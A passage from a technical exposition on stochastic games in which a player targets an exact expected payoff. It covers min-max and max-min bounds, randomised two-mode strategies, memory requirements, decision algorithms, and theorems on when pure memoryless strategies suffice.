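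For discounted sums, the player does not need the bit of memory. The expected sum changes continuously as a memoryless player shifts probability from the minimising actions to the maximising ones, so it takes every value between the minimum and the maximum. In the same arena, with a discount factor of 1/2, playing 1 with probability w at every step gives an expected sum of 2w.

The formula assumes that some strategy attains each extreme. Suppose the payoff is 1 − 1/(T + 1) if player 1 waits T times before first trying to cross, and 0 if player 1 never tries. Longer waits bring the payoff closer to 1, but no strategy reaches it. Player 1 can still attain an expected payoff of 0.6 by waiting once (payoff 0.5) with probability 2/3 and four times (payoff 0.8) with probability 1/3. Main and Randour's theorem on mixtures of pure strategies covers such cases, and for a single payoff the mixture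 needs at most two pure strategies.

Mixing d + 1 pure strategies is enough to meet an exact target for each of d payoffs. The commuter from the first section might care about both the chance of arriving within 40 units of time and the average journey time. Always taking the train gives a chance of about 0.87 and an average of 25. Trying for the train twice and then cycling gives a chance of 1 and an average of about 27.8. Choosing between the two plans with a fair coin gives a chance of about 0.93 and an average of about 26.4. Main and Randour point out that no pure strategy achieves both a chance above 0.9 and an average below 27.

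### Tossing the coin too early

Now suppose player 2 first chooses between two regions, and player 1 then plays alone. Player 1 wants to give c a probability of exactly 0.45. In the wide region, player 1 can give c any probability from 0.2 to 0.8, and in the narrow region, any probability from 0.4 to 0.6.

If player 1 tosses the coin before the game, with weights that suit the narrow region, the minimising strategy gets (0.6 − 0.45)/0.2 = 3/4. This gives 0.45 in the narrow region, but 3/4 × 0.2 + 1/4 × 0.8 = 0.35 in the wide one, so player 2 chooses the wide one. Player 1 should wait for player 2's choice and then toss:

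| Region | Range | Weight on minimising | Weight on maximising | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wide | 0.2 to 0.8 | 0.35/0.6 = 7/12 | 5/12 | 0.45 |
| narrow | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.15/0.2 = 3/4 | 1/4 | 0.45 |

Player 1 can guarantee exactly the values from 0.4 to 0.6 in this way. Player 1 could attain 0.3 in the wide region, but player 2 would choose the narrow one. If the ranges were 0.2 to 0.4 and 0.5 to 0.8, which do not overlap, player 1 could not guarantee any exact value.

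For a game that ends after a fixed number of steps, the backward method for several bounds also finds every exact value that player 1 can guarantee. It computes a range of exact values at each state instead of a set of vectors. If a chance move has any probability, however small, of leading to a state where player 1 can guarantee no exact value, then player 1 can guarantee none at the chance move either.

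### An arena that neither player wins

Chen and colleagues show the effect of such a branch in an arena with five states. From s₁, the play moves at random to s₂ or s₃, with probability 1/2 each. Player 1 owns s₂ and player 2 owns s₃. At each of these states, the owner chooses whether the play moves to s₄ or s₅, where it stays forever. Player 1 wants the play to reach s₄ with probability exactly 1/2.

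Let p be the probability that player 1 chooses s₄ in s₂, and q the probability that player 2 chooses it in s₃. The play then reaches s₄ with probability (p + q)/2.

Player 1 has no winning strategy. Whatever p is, player 2 can choose s₄ for certain, which gives p/2 + 1/2, or s₅ for certain, which gives p/2. These results differ by 1/2, so at least one differs from the target probability.

Player 2 has no winning strategy either. Whatever q is, player 1 can reply with p = 1 − q, and the probability is (1 − q + q)/2 = 1/2.

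Whoever commits to a strategy first therefore loses. With an ordinary payoff, the order of commitment would not affect the value of the game. Here, player 1 can choose in s₂ so as to attain the required probability only by knowing what player 2 would have done in s₃, on the branch the play did not take.

One half is the only target in this arena for which neither player has a winning strategy. If the target is 0.4, player 2 wins by always choosing s₄, because the probability is then at least one half. If it is 0.6, player 2 wins by always choosing s₅.

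### The values that player 1 can guarantee

In larger arenas, two bounds do most of the work. Write π for player 1's strategies, σ for player 2's, and E[f] for the expected payoff that a pair of strategies produces:

L = inf over π of sup over σ of E[f], the min-max value,

H = sup over π of inf over σ of E[f], the max-min value.

L is the lowest payoff player 1 can hold player 2 to when player 2 tries to raise it. H is the highest payoff player 1 can secure when player 2 tries to lower it. Because player 2 has opposite aims in the two cases, either L or H may be larger. In the example with two regions, L = 0.4 and H = 0.6.

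If L is larger than H after some history, player 1 can no longer guarantee any exact expected payoff from that point. Against any strategy of player 1, player 2 has replies that bring the expected payoff arbitrarily close to L or above it, and others that bring it arbitrarily close to H or below it. Since L is larger than H, two of these replies give different payoffs, and no target can equal both. In s₃ of the five-state arena, L = 1 and H = 0, because player 2 alone decides the outcome.

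Theorem 1 of Chen and colleagues makes three assumptions:

- The game is stopping: whatever the players do, the play reaches a terminal state, one it can never leave, with probability 1.
- The payoff is linearly bounded: there are constants a and b such that a play with k non-terminal states has a payoff between −(ak + b) and ak + b.
- There is no history after which L is larger than H.

Player 1 can then guarantee the exact value x if and only if L ≤ x ≤ H at the start.

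The second assumption is mild, since probabilities of reaching a target, parity conditions, total rewards and discounted sums all meet it. The third matters, as the five-state arena shows. The problem there appears only in s₃, since L and H are both 1/2 at the start and the bounds at that state seem to allow the target 1/2.

If player 1 can avoid a lost history, we can delete the moves that lead to it and compute L and H again. With fewer moves for player 1, L can only rise and H can only fall, so new lost states may appear and we may have to repeat this several times. If player 1 has no strategy that keeps the probability of a lost history at 0 against every strategy of player 2, no exact target is attainable.

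### Two modes and a running target

One half of the theorem has a short proof. If x is below L, player 2 can always push the payoff above x, and if x is above H, player 2 can push it below x. Proving the other half requires a strategy for player 1.

Take the probability of reaching a target as the payoff. Player 1 plays in one of two modes, low or high, and keeps a running target, the probability of success that the rest of the play has to deliver. In state s the running target is L(s) in low mode and H(s) in high mode. Player 1 begins in low mode with probability (H − x)/(H − L), so the running target is x on average. Then:

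1. In a state of player 1, low mode plays the minimising move and high mode the maximising move. The next state has the same L or H, so the running target stays as it was.
2. After a chance move, player 1 stays in the same mode. The values of L at the possible next states average out to the L of the current state, and likewise for H.
3. After player 2 moves from s to t, player 1 tosses a new coin. The mixing formula, applied to the range from L(t) to H(t), gives the probability of each mode that keeps the running target the same on average.

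The third step works only if the old running target lies between L(t) and H(t). Suppose the old target was L(s). Since player 2 pushes the payoff up in the definition of L, L(s) is the largest L among the states that player 2 can move to, so L(t) ≤ L(s). Similarly, H(s) ≤ H(t). Since no history is lost, L(s) ≤ H(s), and therefore L(t) ≤ L(s) ≤ H(t). The argument for high mode is the same.

The running target therefore averages x at every step, whatever player 2 does, and at a terminal state it equals the payoff. The play ends with probability 1, and the probability of a very long play shrinks exponentially with its length. If the payoff grows at most linearly with length, very long plays therefore contribute little to its expected value.

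In the example with two regions and a target of 0.45, player 1 starts in low mode (running target 0.4) with probability 3/4 and in high mode (running target 0.6) with probability 1/4. If player 2 chooses the wide region, player 1 uses the minimising strategy with probability 2/3 in low mode and 1/3 in high mode. The total probability of minimising is therefore 3/4 × 2/3 + 1/4 × 1/3 = 7/12, the weight in the table above. If player 2 chooses the narrow region, player 1 always minimises in low mode and always maximises in high mode, so the total probability of minimising is 3/4.

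Player 2 would gain nothing by finding out the mode, because each coin keeps the running target the same on average whichever move player 2 makes.

### How much memory this takes

A finite-memory strategy can choose its moves at random, and it can also update its memory at random, as the strategy with two modes does. For exact targets, random memory updates greatly reduce the memory a strategy needs.

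Chen and colleagues prove this with a game of n rounds in which player 1 wants to reach a target with probability exactly one half. In round i, player 2 chooses a or b, and the play then ends with probability 1/2^(i+1). If it ends, it ends at the target if player 2 chose a and at a dead end if player 2 chose b. If the play has not ended after n rounds, player 1 chooses between the target and the dead end.

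With two rounds, the play ends in round 1 with probability 1/4. If it gets to round 2, it ends there with probability 1/8. It reaches player 1 with probability 3/4 × 7/8 = 21/32, and player 1 has to make up for whatever the earlier rounds have sent to the target:

| Player 2's choices | Sent to the target before player 1 moves | Player 1 must choose the target with probability |
|---|---|---|
| a, a | 11/32 | 5/21 |
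| a, b | 8/32 | 8/21 |
| b, a | 3/32 | 13/21 |
| b, b | 0 | 16/21 |

In the first row, for example, 11/32 + 21/32 × 5/21 = 16/32. All four probabilities are different, and n rounds produce 2ⁿ different ones. A strategy whose memory changes deterministically has to remember which history occurred, so it needs at least 2ⁿ memory states, although the arena has only about 5n states. This bound does not depend on small probabilities in the arena, because chains of fair coins can replace them. Chen and colleagues do not know exactly how much memory such strategies need in general.

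With random updates, the two modes are enough. Player 1 tosses a fair coin to decide whether to start in low or high mode. In round 1, player 1 switches from high to low with probability 4/9 after choice a, and from low to high with probability 4/9 after choice b. Round 2 follows the same rule with probability 1/7. At the end, player 1 chooses the target in high mode and the dead end in low mode. After a and a, player 1 is in high mode with probability 1/2 × 5/9 × 6/7 = 5/21, as the table requires, and the other three rows also match. Player 1 no longer has to store the history, because each choice has already changed the probability of being in each mode.

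In general, a strategy with random updates needs at most twice as many memory states as the arena has states, both for reaching a target and for total rewards. For a parity condition tracked by an automaton, the bound is twice the number of arena states times the number of automaton states.

The theorem also covers discounted sums in every finite arena without lost histories, even if the game is not stopping. We can turn a discounted sum into a total reward in a new game, where play continues after each step with probability λ, the discount factor, and otherwise ends. A reward n steps ahead is then collected with probability λⁿ, its weight in the discounted sum. The new game is stopping, so the theorem applies to it.

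### Computing the two bounds

To decide whether player 1 can guarantee x, an algorithm must check that L ≤ H in every state and that x lies between L and H at the start. Both checks are questions about ordinary games in which one player maximises and the other minimises. A pure memoryless strategy can serve as a short proof of the answer, since fixing it leaves a Markov decision process that a computer can check in polynomial time. For parity conditions, the strategies are memoryless once the states include the automaton. Short proofs exist for both "yes" and "no" answers, so the problem is in NP ∩ coNP, and it stays there even if the algorithm asks several such questions in sequence.

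In the simplest of these ordinary games, called simple stochastic games, one player tries to reach a target and the other tries to prevent it. Anne Condon placed them in NP ∩ coNP in 1992. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) notes that no polynomial-time algorithm is known for them, nor for the discounted, long-run average and parity versions, which are equally hard.

In October 2026, *A Quasipolynomial Algorithm for $\ell_\infty$ Contractions* (Soleymani and Farina, 2026) gave a quasipolynomial-time algorithm for simple stochastic games. With d states, the number of steps grows roughly like d raised to a multiple of (log d)², which is faster than any polynomial but far slower than an exponential. At about the same time, OpenAI released quasipolynomial algorithms for long-run average, stochastic and parity games in the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026). Exact targets only require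 comparisons with L and H, so these algorithms also speed up the decision for player 1.

The older method guesses a value for every state and repeatedly recomputes each value from those of the next states. The guesses converge, but this can take exponentially many rounds. Soleymani and Farina instead keep a cube that is certain to contain the correct list of values, with one side for each state. In every round, they find which end of each side they can move inwards without excluding the correct values, and shrink the side to 7/8 of its length. To find these ends, they solve problems with half as many states and combine many weak answers by majority vote.

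### Plays that may never end

Theorem 1 fails without the assumption that the game is stopping, even for the probability of reaching a target. Chen and colleagues give an arena where four states form a loop and each state has one move that leaves the loop. "Lottery" stands for a chance move that leads to the target or to a dead end, with probability 1/2 each.

| State | Owner | Move that leaves the loop | Move along the loop | L | H |
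|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s₀ | player 1 | target | s₁ | 1/2 | 1 |
| s₁ | player 2 | lottery | s₂ | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| s₂ | player 1 | dead end | s₃ | 0 | 1/2 |
| s₃ | player 2 | lottery | s₀ | 1/2 | 1/2 |

L is never larger than H, so no history is lost. If the play starts in s₀, the only attainable probability is 1, by moving straight to the target, although the theorem would allow every probability from 1/2 to 1.

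Suppose player 1 must reach the target with probability exactly 1/2. If player 1 moves to the target from s₀ with any positive probability, player 2 can enter the lottery in s₁, and the total probability of reaching the target is above 1/2. If player 1 moves to the dead end from s₂ with any positive probability, player 2 can enter the lottery in s₃, and the total is below 1/2. The same holds on every later trip round the loop, so player 1 can never leave it. But then player 2 can stay in the loop as well, and the play never reaches the target. For a required probability x between 1/2 and 1, player 1 has to move to the target with probability 2x − 1 on the first visit to s₀, and is then stuck in the same way.

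The two-mode strategy fails here because the play may never end. The running target stays at 1/2 forever and never becomes an actual payoff.

Player 1 can still get as close as desired. To come close to 1/2, player 1 can leave for the target from s₀ with probability 0.01 and for the dead end from s₂ with probability 0.01/0.99. On each trip round the loop, 1% of the plays that began the trip then end at the target and 1% at the dead end. If player 2 never leaves the loop, the play ends with probability 1 and reaches the target with probability exactly 1/2. If player 2 enters the lottery in s₃, the result is again 1/2. Entering it in s₁ on the first trip raises the probability to 0.505, and entering it there on a later trip raises it by less. Smaller chances of leaving make the error smaller. For a probability x above 1/2, player 1 first leaves for the target with probability 2x − 1 and then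 continues with small chances of leaving, as before.

Chen and colleagues add that approximation can fail too, for instance if the move from s₀ to the target leads to the dead end instead. But this change breaks another assumption. Player 1 can no longer move directly to the target, so in s₁ player 2 can keep the play in the loop and hold the probability at 0, or enter the lottery and make it 1/2. So H = 0 and L = 1/2, and exactness is lost. Their example therefore leaves open whether approximation always works when every assumption except stopping holds.

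*Stochastic Games with Disjunctions of Multiple Objectives (Technical Report)* (2021) reports approximation algorithms with guaranteed precision for goals that set a minimum probability for each of several targets, even in games that need not stop. This helps only in part, because requiring an exact probability also sets a maximum, and in a game that may go on forever a play can miss the target without ending anywhere else.

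### Replying to a known strategy

Sometimes player 1 knows how player 2 will behave, for instance because the environment is a machine with a published design. Player 1 then needs only a good reply to each strategy of player 2, rather than a single strategy that works against all of them. Chen and colleagues call this the counter-strategy problem.

Once player 2's strategy σ is fixed, player 1 is effectively alone. The payoff can take any value from some lowest l(σ) to some highest h(σ), and the mixing formula hits everything in between. Player 1 therefore has an exact reply to every strategy if x is at least the largest l(σ) and at most the smallest h(σ):

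sup over σ of inf over π of E[f] ≤ x ≤ inf over σ of sup over π of E[f].

Player 1 tosses the coin once, before the game, so the game does not have to be stopping. At the two ends of the range, an exact reply also requires a best reply to exist. One does not always exist. For example, the waiting-time payoff 1 − 1/(T + 1) never reaches its upper limit of 1.

In the five-state arena, if player 2 chooses q, player 1 can attain any probability from q/2 to (1 + q)/2. The lower end is at most 1/2, reached at q = 1, and the upper end is at least 1/2, reached at q = 0. So 1/2 is the only target for which player 1 can answer every strategy of player 2, which agrees with the earlier proof.

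Chen and colleagues state their theorem only for arenas where the left side of the condition is at most the right side after every history. The five-state arena violates this in s₃, where the left side is 1 and the right side is 0. They also state that if player 2 can force a positive probability of a history that violates the condition, there is no target for which player 1 has a reply to every strategy. The five-state arena is a counterexample, since player 1 can answer every strategy of player 2 by choosing p = 1 − q. Only the bounds at the start matter for this problem.

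### Intervals instead of single values

Chen and colleagues ended their paper by suggesting a target interval instead of a single number. This adds little when Theorem 1 applies, because Player 1 can guarantee an expected payoff between a and b exactly when the interval from a to b overlaps the one from L to H, and can then aim for a value in the overlap.

When player 1 cannot guarantee an exact probability, player 1 may still be able to guarantee an interval. In the five-state arena, player 1 can toss a fair coin in s₂. The probability of reaching s₄ is then 1/4 if player 2 always chooses s₅, 3/4 if player 2 always chooses s₄, and something in between otherwise. Player 1 can therefore guarantee the interval from 1/4 to 3/4, but no interval shorter than 1/2, because player 2 alone can shift the probability by that much. Comparing L and H is no longer enough to determine whether player 1 can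 guarantee a given interval. Both are 1/2 at the start, which lies between 0.4 and 0.6, but player 1 cannot guarantee that interval.

*Decidability Results for Multi-objective Stochastic Games* (Brenguier and Forejt, 2016) covers this problem as a case of a more general one, which is whether player 1 can keep two expected rewards at or above given bounds against every strategy of player 2. To keep the expected value of f between a and b, let the first reward be f with bound a and the second be −f with bound −b. The general problem is decidable for total rewards if the game is stopping, and for discounted rewards in every finite arena. A reward of 1 on reaching a target makes the expected total reward equal to the probability of reaching it. Setting a = b then requires an exact probability, even in arenas with lost histories.

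The pairs of bounds that player 1 can guarantee, plotted as points in the plane, form a convex set. Brenguier and Forejt prove by contradiction that the edge of this set has finitely many corners. If it had infinitely many, they would crowd together at some point. Corners would then also crowd together in the set for one of the next states, at a point where the edge has the same slope. Following these points from state to state leads round a cycle in the arena, and comparing slopes along the cycle produces a contradiction. Because there are finitely many corners, an algorithm can find the whole set and check whether the desired pair belongs to it.

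In 2026, Graf and colleagues still listed decidability as an open problem for arbitrary combinations of bounds when strategies can be randomised and the arena is unrestricted.

Requiring the expected payoff to lie in an interval is different from requiring the payoff of each play to lie in it. If a fair coin toss decides between a play worth 0 and a play worth 1, the expected payoff is 0.5, which is in the interval from 0.4 to 0.6, but neither play's payoff is. *Quantitative games with interval objectives* (2014) studies requirements on each play, in games without chance, where a player wins if the play's long-run average, discounted sum or total falls into one of several intervals.

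## Which general results need a payoff

Researchers had expected payoffs in mind when they proved many of the general theorems about stochastic games. Some depend on averaging and fail for the exact-half goal. Others rely only on comparisons between distributions, so they hold for any ranking.

| Result | Rankings it covers |
|---|---|
| Against chance alone, some pure strategy does at least as well as any given randomised one | expected payoffs, and some others such as pass marks |
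| Every two-player game has a value | bounded payoffs |
| Player 1 has a pure memoryless optimal strategy if interleaving two plays never beats both of them | bounded payoffs that ignore any finite beginning |
| If pure memoryless strategies suffice for each player alone, they suffice for two players | all |
| The same for pure strategies with a fixed finite memory | all total rankings |
| A test for whether a fixed memory suffices for one player | payoffs, and other total rankings for which mixing is useless |

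### Pure strategies against chance alone

Suppose player 1 faces only chance and uses a randomised strategy. Player 1 could instead make all the random choices before the game, by drawing an action for each history that ends in one of player 1's states, using the probabilities the strategy prescribes there. Together, these draws make up a pure strategy. Histories get longer as a play goes on, so a play uses each draw at most once, and every history keeps its original probability. The randomised strategy therefore produces the same distribution over plays as a mixture of pure strategies.

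The expected payoff of a randomized strategy is the average of the expected payoffs of the pure strategies it randomizes over, so some pure strategy does at least as well. *Randomness for Free* (Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues, 2010) traces this result to a theorem of the set theorist Donald Martin and extends it to a player who sees only part of the current state.

The pure strategy may need far more memory than the randomised one. In the arena with one state and two actions, coloured 1 and 0, a player who tosses a fair coin at every step needs no memory. Each pure strategy in the corresponding mixture follows one infinite sequence of toss results. Main and Randour point out that such mixtures can require uncountably many pure strategies, including some with infinite memory. In this arena, all but countably many of them need infinite memory, because a pure strategy with finite memory eventually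 repeats the same cycle of actions.

The four von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions are not enough for this result without dominance, because the mixture can be uncountable. For example, the endless-coin score meets all four conditions but ranks the fair coin above every pure strategy in this arena.

For the exact-half goal, a single coin toss between "always 1" and "always 0" beats every pure strategy in this arena. Pure strategies can also fall short when two payoffs are combined. *Simplicity Lies in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) gives an example where every pure strategy is certain to visit one of two states and never visits the other, so only a randomised strategy can give both a positive chance of being visited.

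Some goals that no expected payoff can express still never require a randomised strategy. One example is the goal of giving c a probability of at least 0.9. If a randomised strategy meets this goal, the pure strategies in its mixture give c an average probability of at least 0.9, so at least one of them meets it too.

The averaging argument does not work against an opponent, who can choose a different reply to each pure strategy. An example from Chatterjee and colleagues amounts to a guessing game in which player 2 secretly picks left or right, player 1 guesses, and a wrong guess starts another round. If player 1 uses a pure strategy, player 2 can always pick the other side, so player 1 never wins. If player 1 tosses a fair coin for every guess, player 1 eventually wins with probability 1. Randomising helps here because player 1 cannot see player 2's choice. When the players move in turn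 and see everything, pure strategies are enough again, but the proof needs a theorem about values.

### Games with a value

Martin published that theorem in 1998. Gimbert and Kelmendi (2018), in *Two-Player Perfect-Information Shift-Invariant Submixing Stochastic Games Are Half-Positional*, state it for finite arenas and payoffs f that are bounded and measurable. If π again stands for player 1's strategies and σ for player 2's, then

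sup over π of inf over σ of E[f] = inf over σ of sup over π of E[f].

On the left, player 1 commits to a strategy first and player 2 replies, while on the right player 2 commits first. Replying is never a disadvantage, so the left side cannot be larger than the right. By the theorem, the two sides are equal, and their common value is the value of the game.

Each player can then secure the value to within any positive margin, but may be unable to secure it exactly, as with the earlier waiting-time payoff 1 − 1/(T + 1). Chatterjee and colleagues explain that if the payoff is the indicator of an event, pure strategies are enough to come within the margin. If the players choose their moves at the same time, the value still exists, but they may have to randomise.

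Martin's theorem allows very complicated payoffs, but it does not cover the exact-half grade, because that grade depends on the whole distribution. For this grade, the left side of the equation is 0 and the right side is 1 in the five-state arena that neither player wins.

Other theorems build on the existence of a value. Gimbert and Kelmendi study payoffs with two properties:

- Changing a finite beginning of a play never changes its payoff.
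- If we interleave two colour sequences in any way, the payoff of the result is never higher than both of theirs.

Player 1 then has a pure memoryless optimal strategy in every two-player game. Part of the proof needs numbers that can be averaged, because it follows the value of the current state as the play goes on. While both players choose moves that preserve the value, it stays the same on average, so the proof can compare the starting value with the values much later.

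The long-run average, taken as an upper limit, has both properties, because the running average of an interleaved sequence is a weighted average of the running averages of its parts. The lower limit lacks the second property. For example, the earlier sequence with ever longer blocks of 0s and 1s has a lower limit of 0, and so does its complement, but taking one colour from each in turn gives a sequence whose average is 1/2. Pure memoryless strategies are nevertheless enough for the lower limit, so a payoff that fails this test can still have simple optimal strategies.

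### From one player to two

Two players can have optimal strategies without a numerical payoff. A pair of strategies is optimal if neither player can get a better distribution over outcomes by changing strategy alone. Gimbert and Zielonka use this definition to reduce two-player games to one-player games for any ranking of distributions. Either player may control the one-player game, so the reduction also depends on the opponent's version of the goal.

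Their theorem concerns classes of games with three properties:

- Removing actions from a game in the class gives another game in the class, provided every state keeps at least one action.
- Splitting a game in the class at any state gives another game in the class.
- The players may use every pure memoryless strategy.

To split a game at a state ω, we make a separate copy of all the other states for each action available in ω. The copies record which action the player took on the last visit to ω. Suppose that actions a and b both lead from ω to a state r, and r leads back to ω. The split has the states ω, r_a and r_b, and the play passes through r_a after action a and through r_b after action b. Splitting gives the players no new possibilities, because every strategy in the split corresponds to one in the original game that remembers the last action at ω, and both produce the same distribution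 over colour sequences. The class must allow both strategies.

The theorem says that if every one-player game in the class has pure memoryless optimal strategies, so does every two-player game in the class. The class can consist of all stochastic games with a given ranking, or of all deterministic games with pure strategies. (The printed version for stochastic games has the word "deterministic" in both its assumption and its conclusion, but the surrounding text shows that it covers all stochastic games.)

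The proof uses induction on the number of spare actions, which are all but one of the actions in each state. If there are none, nobody has a choice. If only one player has choices, the assumption applies directly. Otherwise, player 1 has at least two actions, say a and b, in some state ω.

1. Keep only action a at ω. This game has fewer spare actions, so it has an optimal pair of pure memoryless strategies, π_a for player 1 and σ_a for player 2. Keeping only b gives a pair π_b and σ_b.
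2. In the split at ω, let player 2 follow σ_a in the copies for a and σ_b in the copies for b. Call this strategy σ.
3. If player 2 always uses σ, only player 1 has choices, so player 1 has a pure memoryless best reply. It takes a single action at ω. Suppose this is a.
4. Let player 1 use π_a.

If the play starts in a copy for a, the strategies π_a and σ form an optimal pair. Player 2 cannot improve because player 1 always takes a at ω, so the play stays in the copies for a, where σ_a is a best reply to π_a. Player 1 cannot improve either. No strategy does better against σ than the best reply from step 3, which also stays in the copies for a, and there π_a does at least as well against σ_a.

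In the original arena, π_a is still memoryless, but σ has to depend on player 1's last action at ω. Repeating the construction at one of player 2's states gives another optimal pair, in which player 2's strategy is memoryless. When the players' interests are opposed, they can combine strategies from different optimal pairs, so the two memoryless strategies also form an optimal pair.

The proof uses only comparisons between distributions and the transitivity of the ranking. It involves no mixtures of distributions or averages of any kind, and the ranking need not be total.

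Gimbert and Zielonka apply the theorem to the ranking by the upper limit of expected averages, which has no payoff because it fails the tie test. In a finite Markov decision process, let g be the highest long-run average that a pure memoryless strategy achieves from the starting state. Under any strategy, the expected total reward of the first n steps exceeds g × n by at most a constant independent of n, so the upper limit of the expected averages is at most g. Cyrus Derman proved in 1962 that pure memoryless strategies are enough for one player, and the theorem extends this result to two players.

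### A memory that works in every arena

Many goals require memory, but the same memory may work in every arena. Bouyer and colleagues describe this memory as an automaton that reads the colours of a play and, for example, tracks the highest colour so far. The designer chooses the automaton once for the goal, and only the strategy built on it changes from arena to arena.

Suppose player 1 can always play optimally with one automaton when playing alone, and player 2 with another. Bouyer and colleagues prove that in two-player games, each player can then play optimally by running both automata side by side. If the automata have two and three states, each player needs at most six memory states. All the strategies are pure, and the theorem holds for every total ranking.

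The proof stores the memory in the arena by pairing each state with the current state of the automaton. A strategy that uses the automaton is memoryless in the larger arena, so the proof can adapt the earlier induction. That induction removes actions, which may leave an arena that is not a complete set of such pairs. Bouyer and colleagues therefore work with all arenas where the current state determines the state of the automaton. Removing actions and splitting both preserve this property.

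They also show that the same memory is enough to play optimally after every history, including histories that arise only from an opponent's mistakes. An optimal strategy may play badly in situations that a good opponent would avoid. Suppose the memory is already part of the arena, and an optimal pure memoryless strategy is not optimal after some history with colours w that ends in s. We can add a new starting state and a chain of moves that produces w and leads to s. A pure memoryless strategy that is optimal from all the starting states must then play optimally after w. If this strategy is not optimal after another history, we add another chain. Each round gives a different strategy, and a finite arena has finitely many pure memoryless strategies, so the process ends.

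This argument works only if the same memory is also enough in the extended arenas. Bouyer and colleagues cite a goal about energy levels for which the memory needed grows with the arena. For this goal, finite memory is enough to play optimally in each deterministic arena, but playing optimally after every history requires infinite memory.

### Where the payoff enters

To apply these theorems, we still need to know what memory a single player needs. Bouyer and colleagues give a test with two conditions on the ranking and the automaton:

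- Monotony: if one continuation of the game is better than another after some finite colour sequence, it is at least as good after every other sequence that leaves the automaton in the same state.
- Selectivity: if a player keeps returning to the same choice with the automaton in the same state, always making the same choice is at least as good as switching.

Pure strategies with this memory are enough in all one-player stochastic arenas if and only if the ranking meets both conditions. Bouyer and colleagues introduce the result as one about payoff functions, but the theorem assumes only that "mixing is useless", meaning that improving part of a mixture never makes the whole worse.

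The converse holds even without this assumption. Suppose one continuation is better after w and another is better after w′, although both sequences leave the automaton in the same state. We can build an arena with two starting states, one producing w and the other w′, and both leading to a choice between the two continuations. A pure strategy that uses this automaton as its memory has to choose the same continuation in both cases, so it chooses the worse one in one of them.

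The other direction uses induction on the number of choices, and the assumption is needed at only one step. Take a state t with several actions. By monotony, one of these actions is best whenever the play reaches t. To show that always taking this action is optimal, the proof takes any other strategy and splits its distribution into one part for the plays that never reach t and one part for each history that reaches t for the first time. By monotony and selectivity, always taking the chosen action from t onwards is at least as good in each part that reaches t. The proof then replaces all of these parts at once, which is guaranteed to make the whole distribution at least as good only if mixing is useless.

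The exact-half goal fails at this step. In the earlier coin arena, where the heads branch shows c, showing c after tails is as good as not showing it if the tails branch is considered alone, but showing it raises the overall probability of c from 1/2 to 1.

No expected payoff can express the safety-first ranking either, but this step still holds for it if its rewards are bounded. Replacing parts of a mixture with parts at least as good never raises the total crash probability. If the total stays the same, each part's crash probability also stays the same, so no part loses expected reward. The test therefore also works for safety-first goals. Bouyer and colleagues note that for lexicographic goals about reaching some targets and avoiding others, the memory needed depends only on the number of targets.

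In deterministic arenas with pure strategies, there is only one play and nothing to mix, so the test works for every total ranking.

### Simple strategies are a separate matter

Whether a goal has a payoff does not determine whether it has simple optimal strategies. All four combinations occur:

| | Pure memoryless strategies suffice | They do not suffice |
|---|---|---|
| Has a payoff | discounted sum, long-run average, parity condition | highest colour seen is even |
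| Has no payoff | upper limit of expected averages | colour with probability exactly one half |

The goal "highest colour seen is even" resembles the parity condition, but it counts colours that appear only once. Its payoff is 1 if the highest colour in the play is even and 0 otherwise. Florian Horn found an arena where this goal needs memory, and Gimbert and Zielonka published it. With the colours adjusted to this version of the goal, it looks like this, with player 1 making the only choice:

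| State | Action | Colour | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| w | idle | 1 | w |
| w | try | 1 | x with probability 1/2, y with probability 1/2 |
| x | return | 2 | w |
| y | return | 3 | w |

The best strategy is to try exactly once and then idle, since trying again after a 2 only risks a 3. With this strategy, the highest colour is 2 with probability 1/2 and 3 otherwise, so the expected payoff is 1/2.

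A memoryless player cannot stop after one attempt. If the player tries with any positive probability at each visit to w, colour 3 eventually appears with probability 1. If the player never tries, the highest colour is 1. The expected payoff is 0 either way.

In deterministic arenas, pure memoryless strategies are enough for this goal. For stochastic arenas, Bouyer and colleagues use their test to show that remembering the highest colour so far is enough. Monotony holds because two histories with the same highest colour m have the same winning continuations. For selectivity, suppose the player keeps returning to a choice while the highest colour remains m. If m is even and some strategy is certain to return every time, the player can repeat one action for ever and win for certain. Otherwise, returning for ever either loses or has probability 0. The player can then win only if the play eventually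 settles on one side of the choice, so committing to the better side from the start does at least as well. The opponent's goal is the same with odd and even colours swapped, so this memory is also enough in two-player games.

The exact-half goal needs memory too if the player uses pure strategies. Suppose player 1 has three actions in a state s:

- "Toss" produces the colour heads or tails, with probability 1/2 each, and returns to s.
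- "Show" produces c and then 0 for ever.
- "Stop" produces 0 for ever.

A pure memoryless strategy takes the same action at every visit to s. If that action is to toss or stop, c never appears, and if it is to show c, c appears with probability 1. A player who remembers the last toss can toss once, then show c after heads and stop after tails, so that c appears with probability one half. This requires three memory states: "no toss yet", "heads" and "tails". A randomised player needs no memory here and can choose between "show" and "stop" with equal probability.

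Without "toss", no pure strategy meets the goal, even with unlimited memory. The one-to-two-player theorem still holds for the exact-half goal, but it can't be applied to the class of all stochastic games because the one-player games don't satisfy its assumption.
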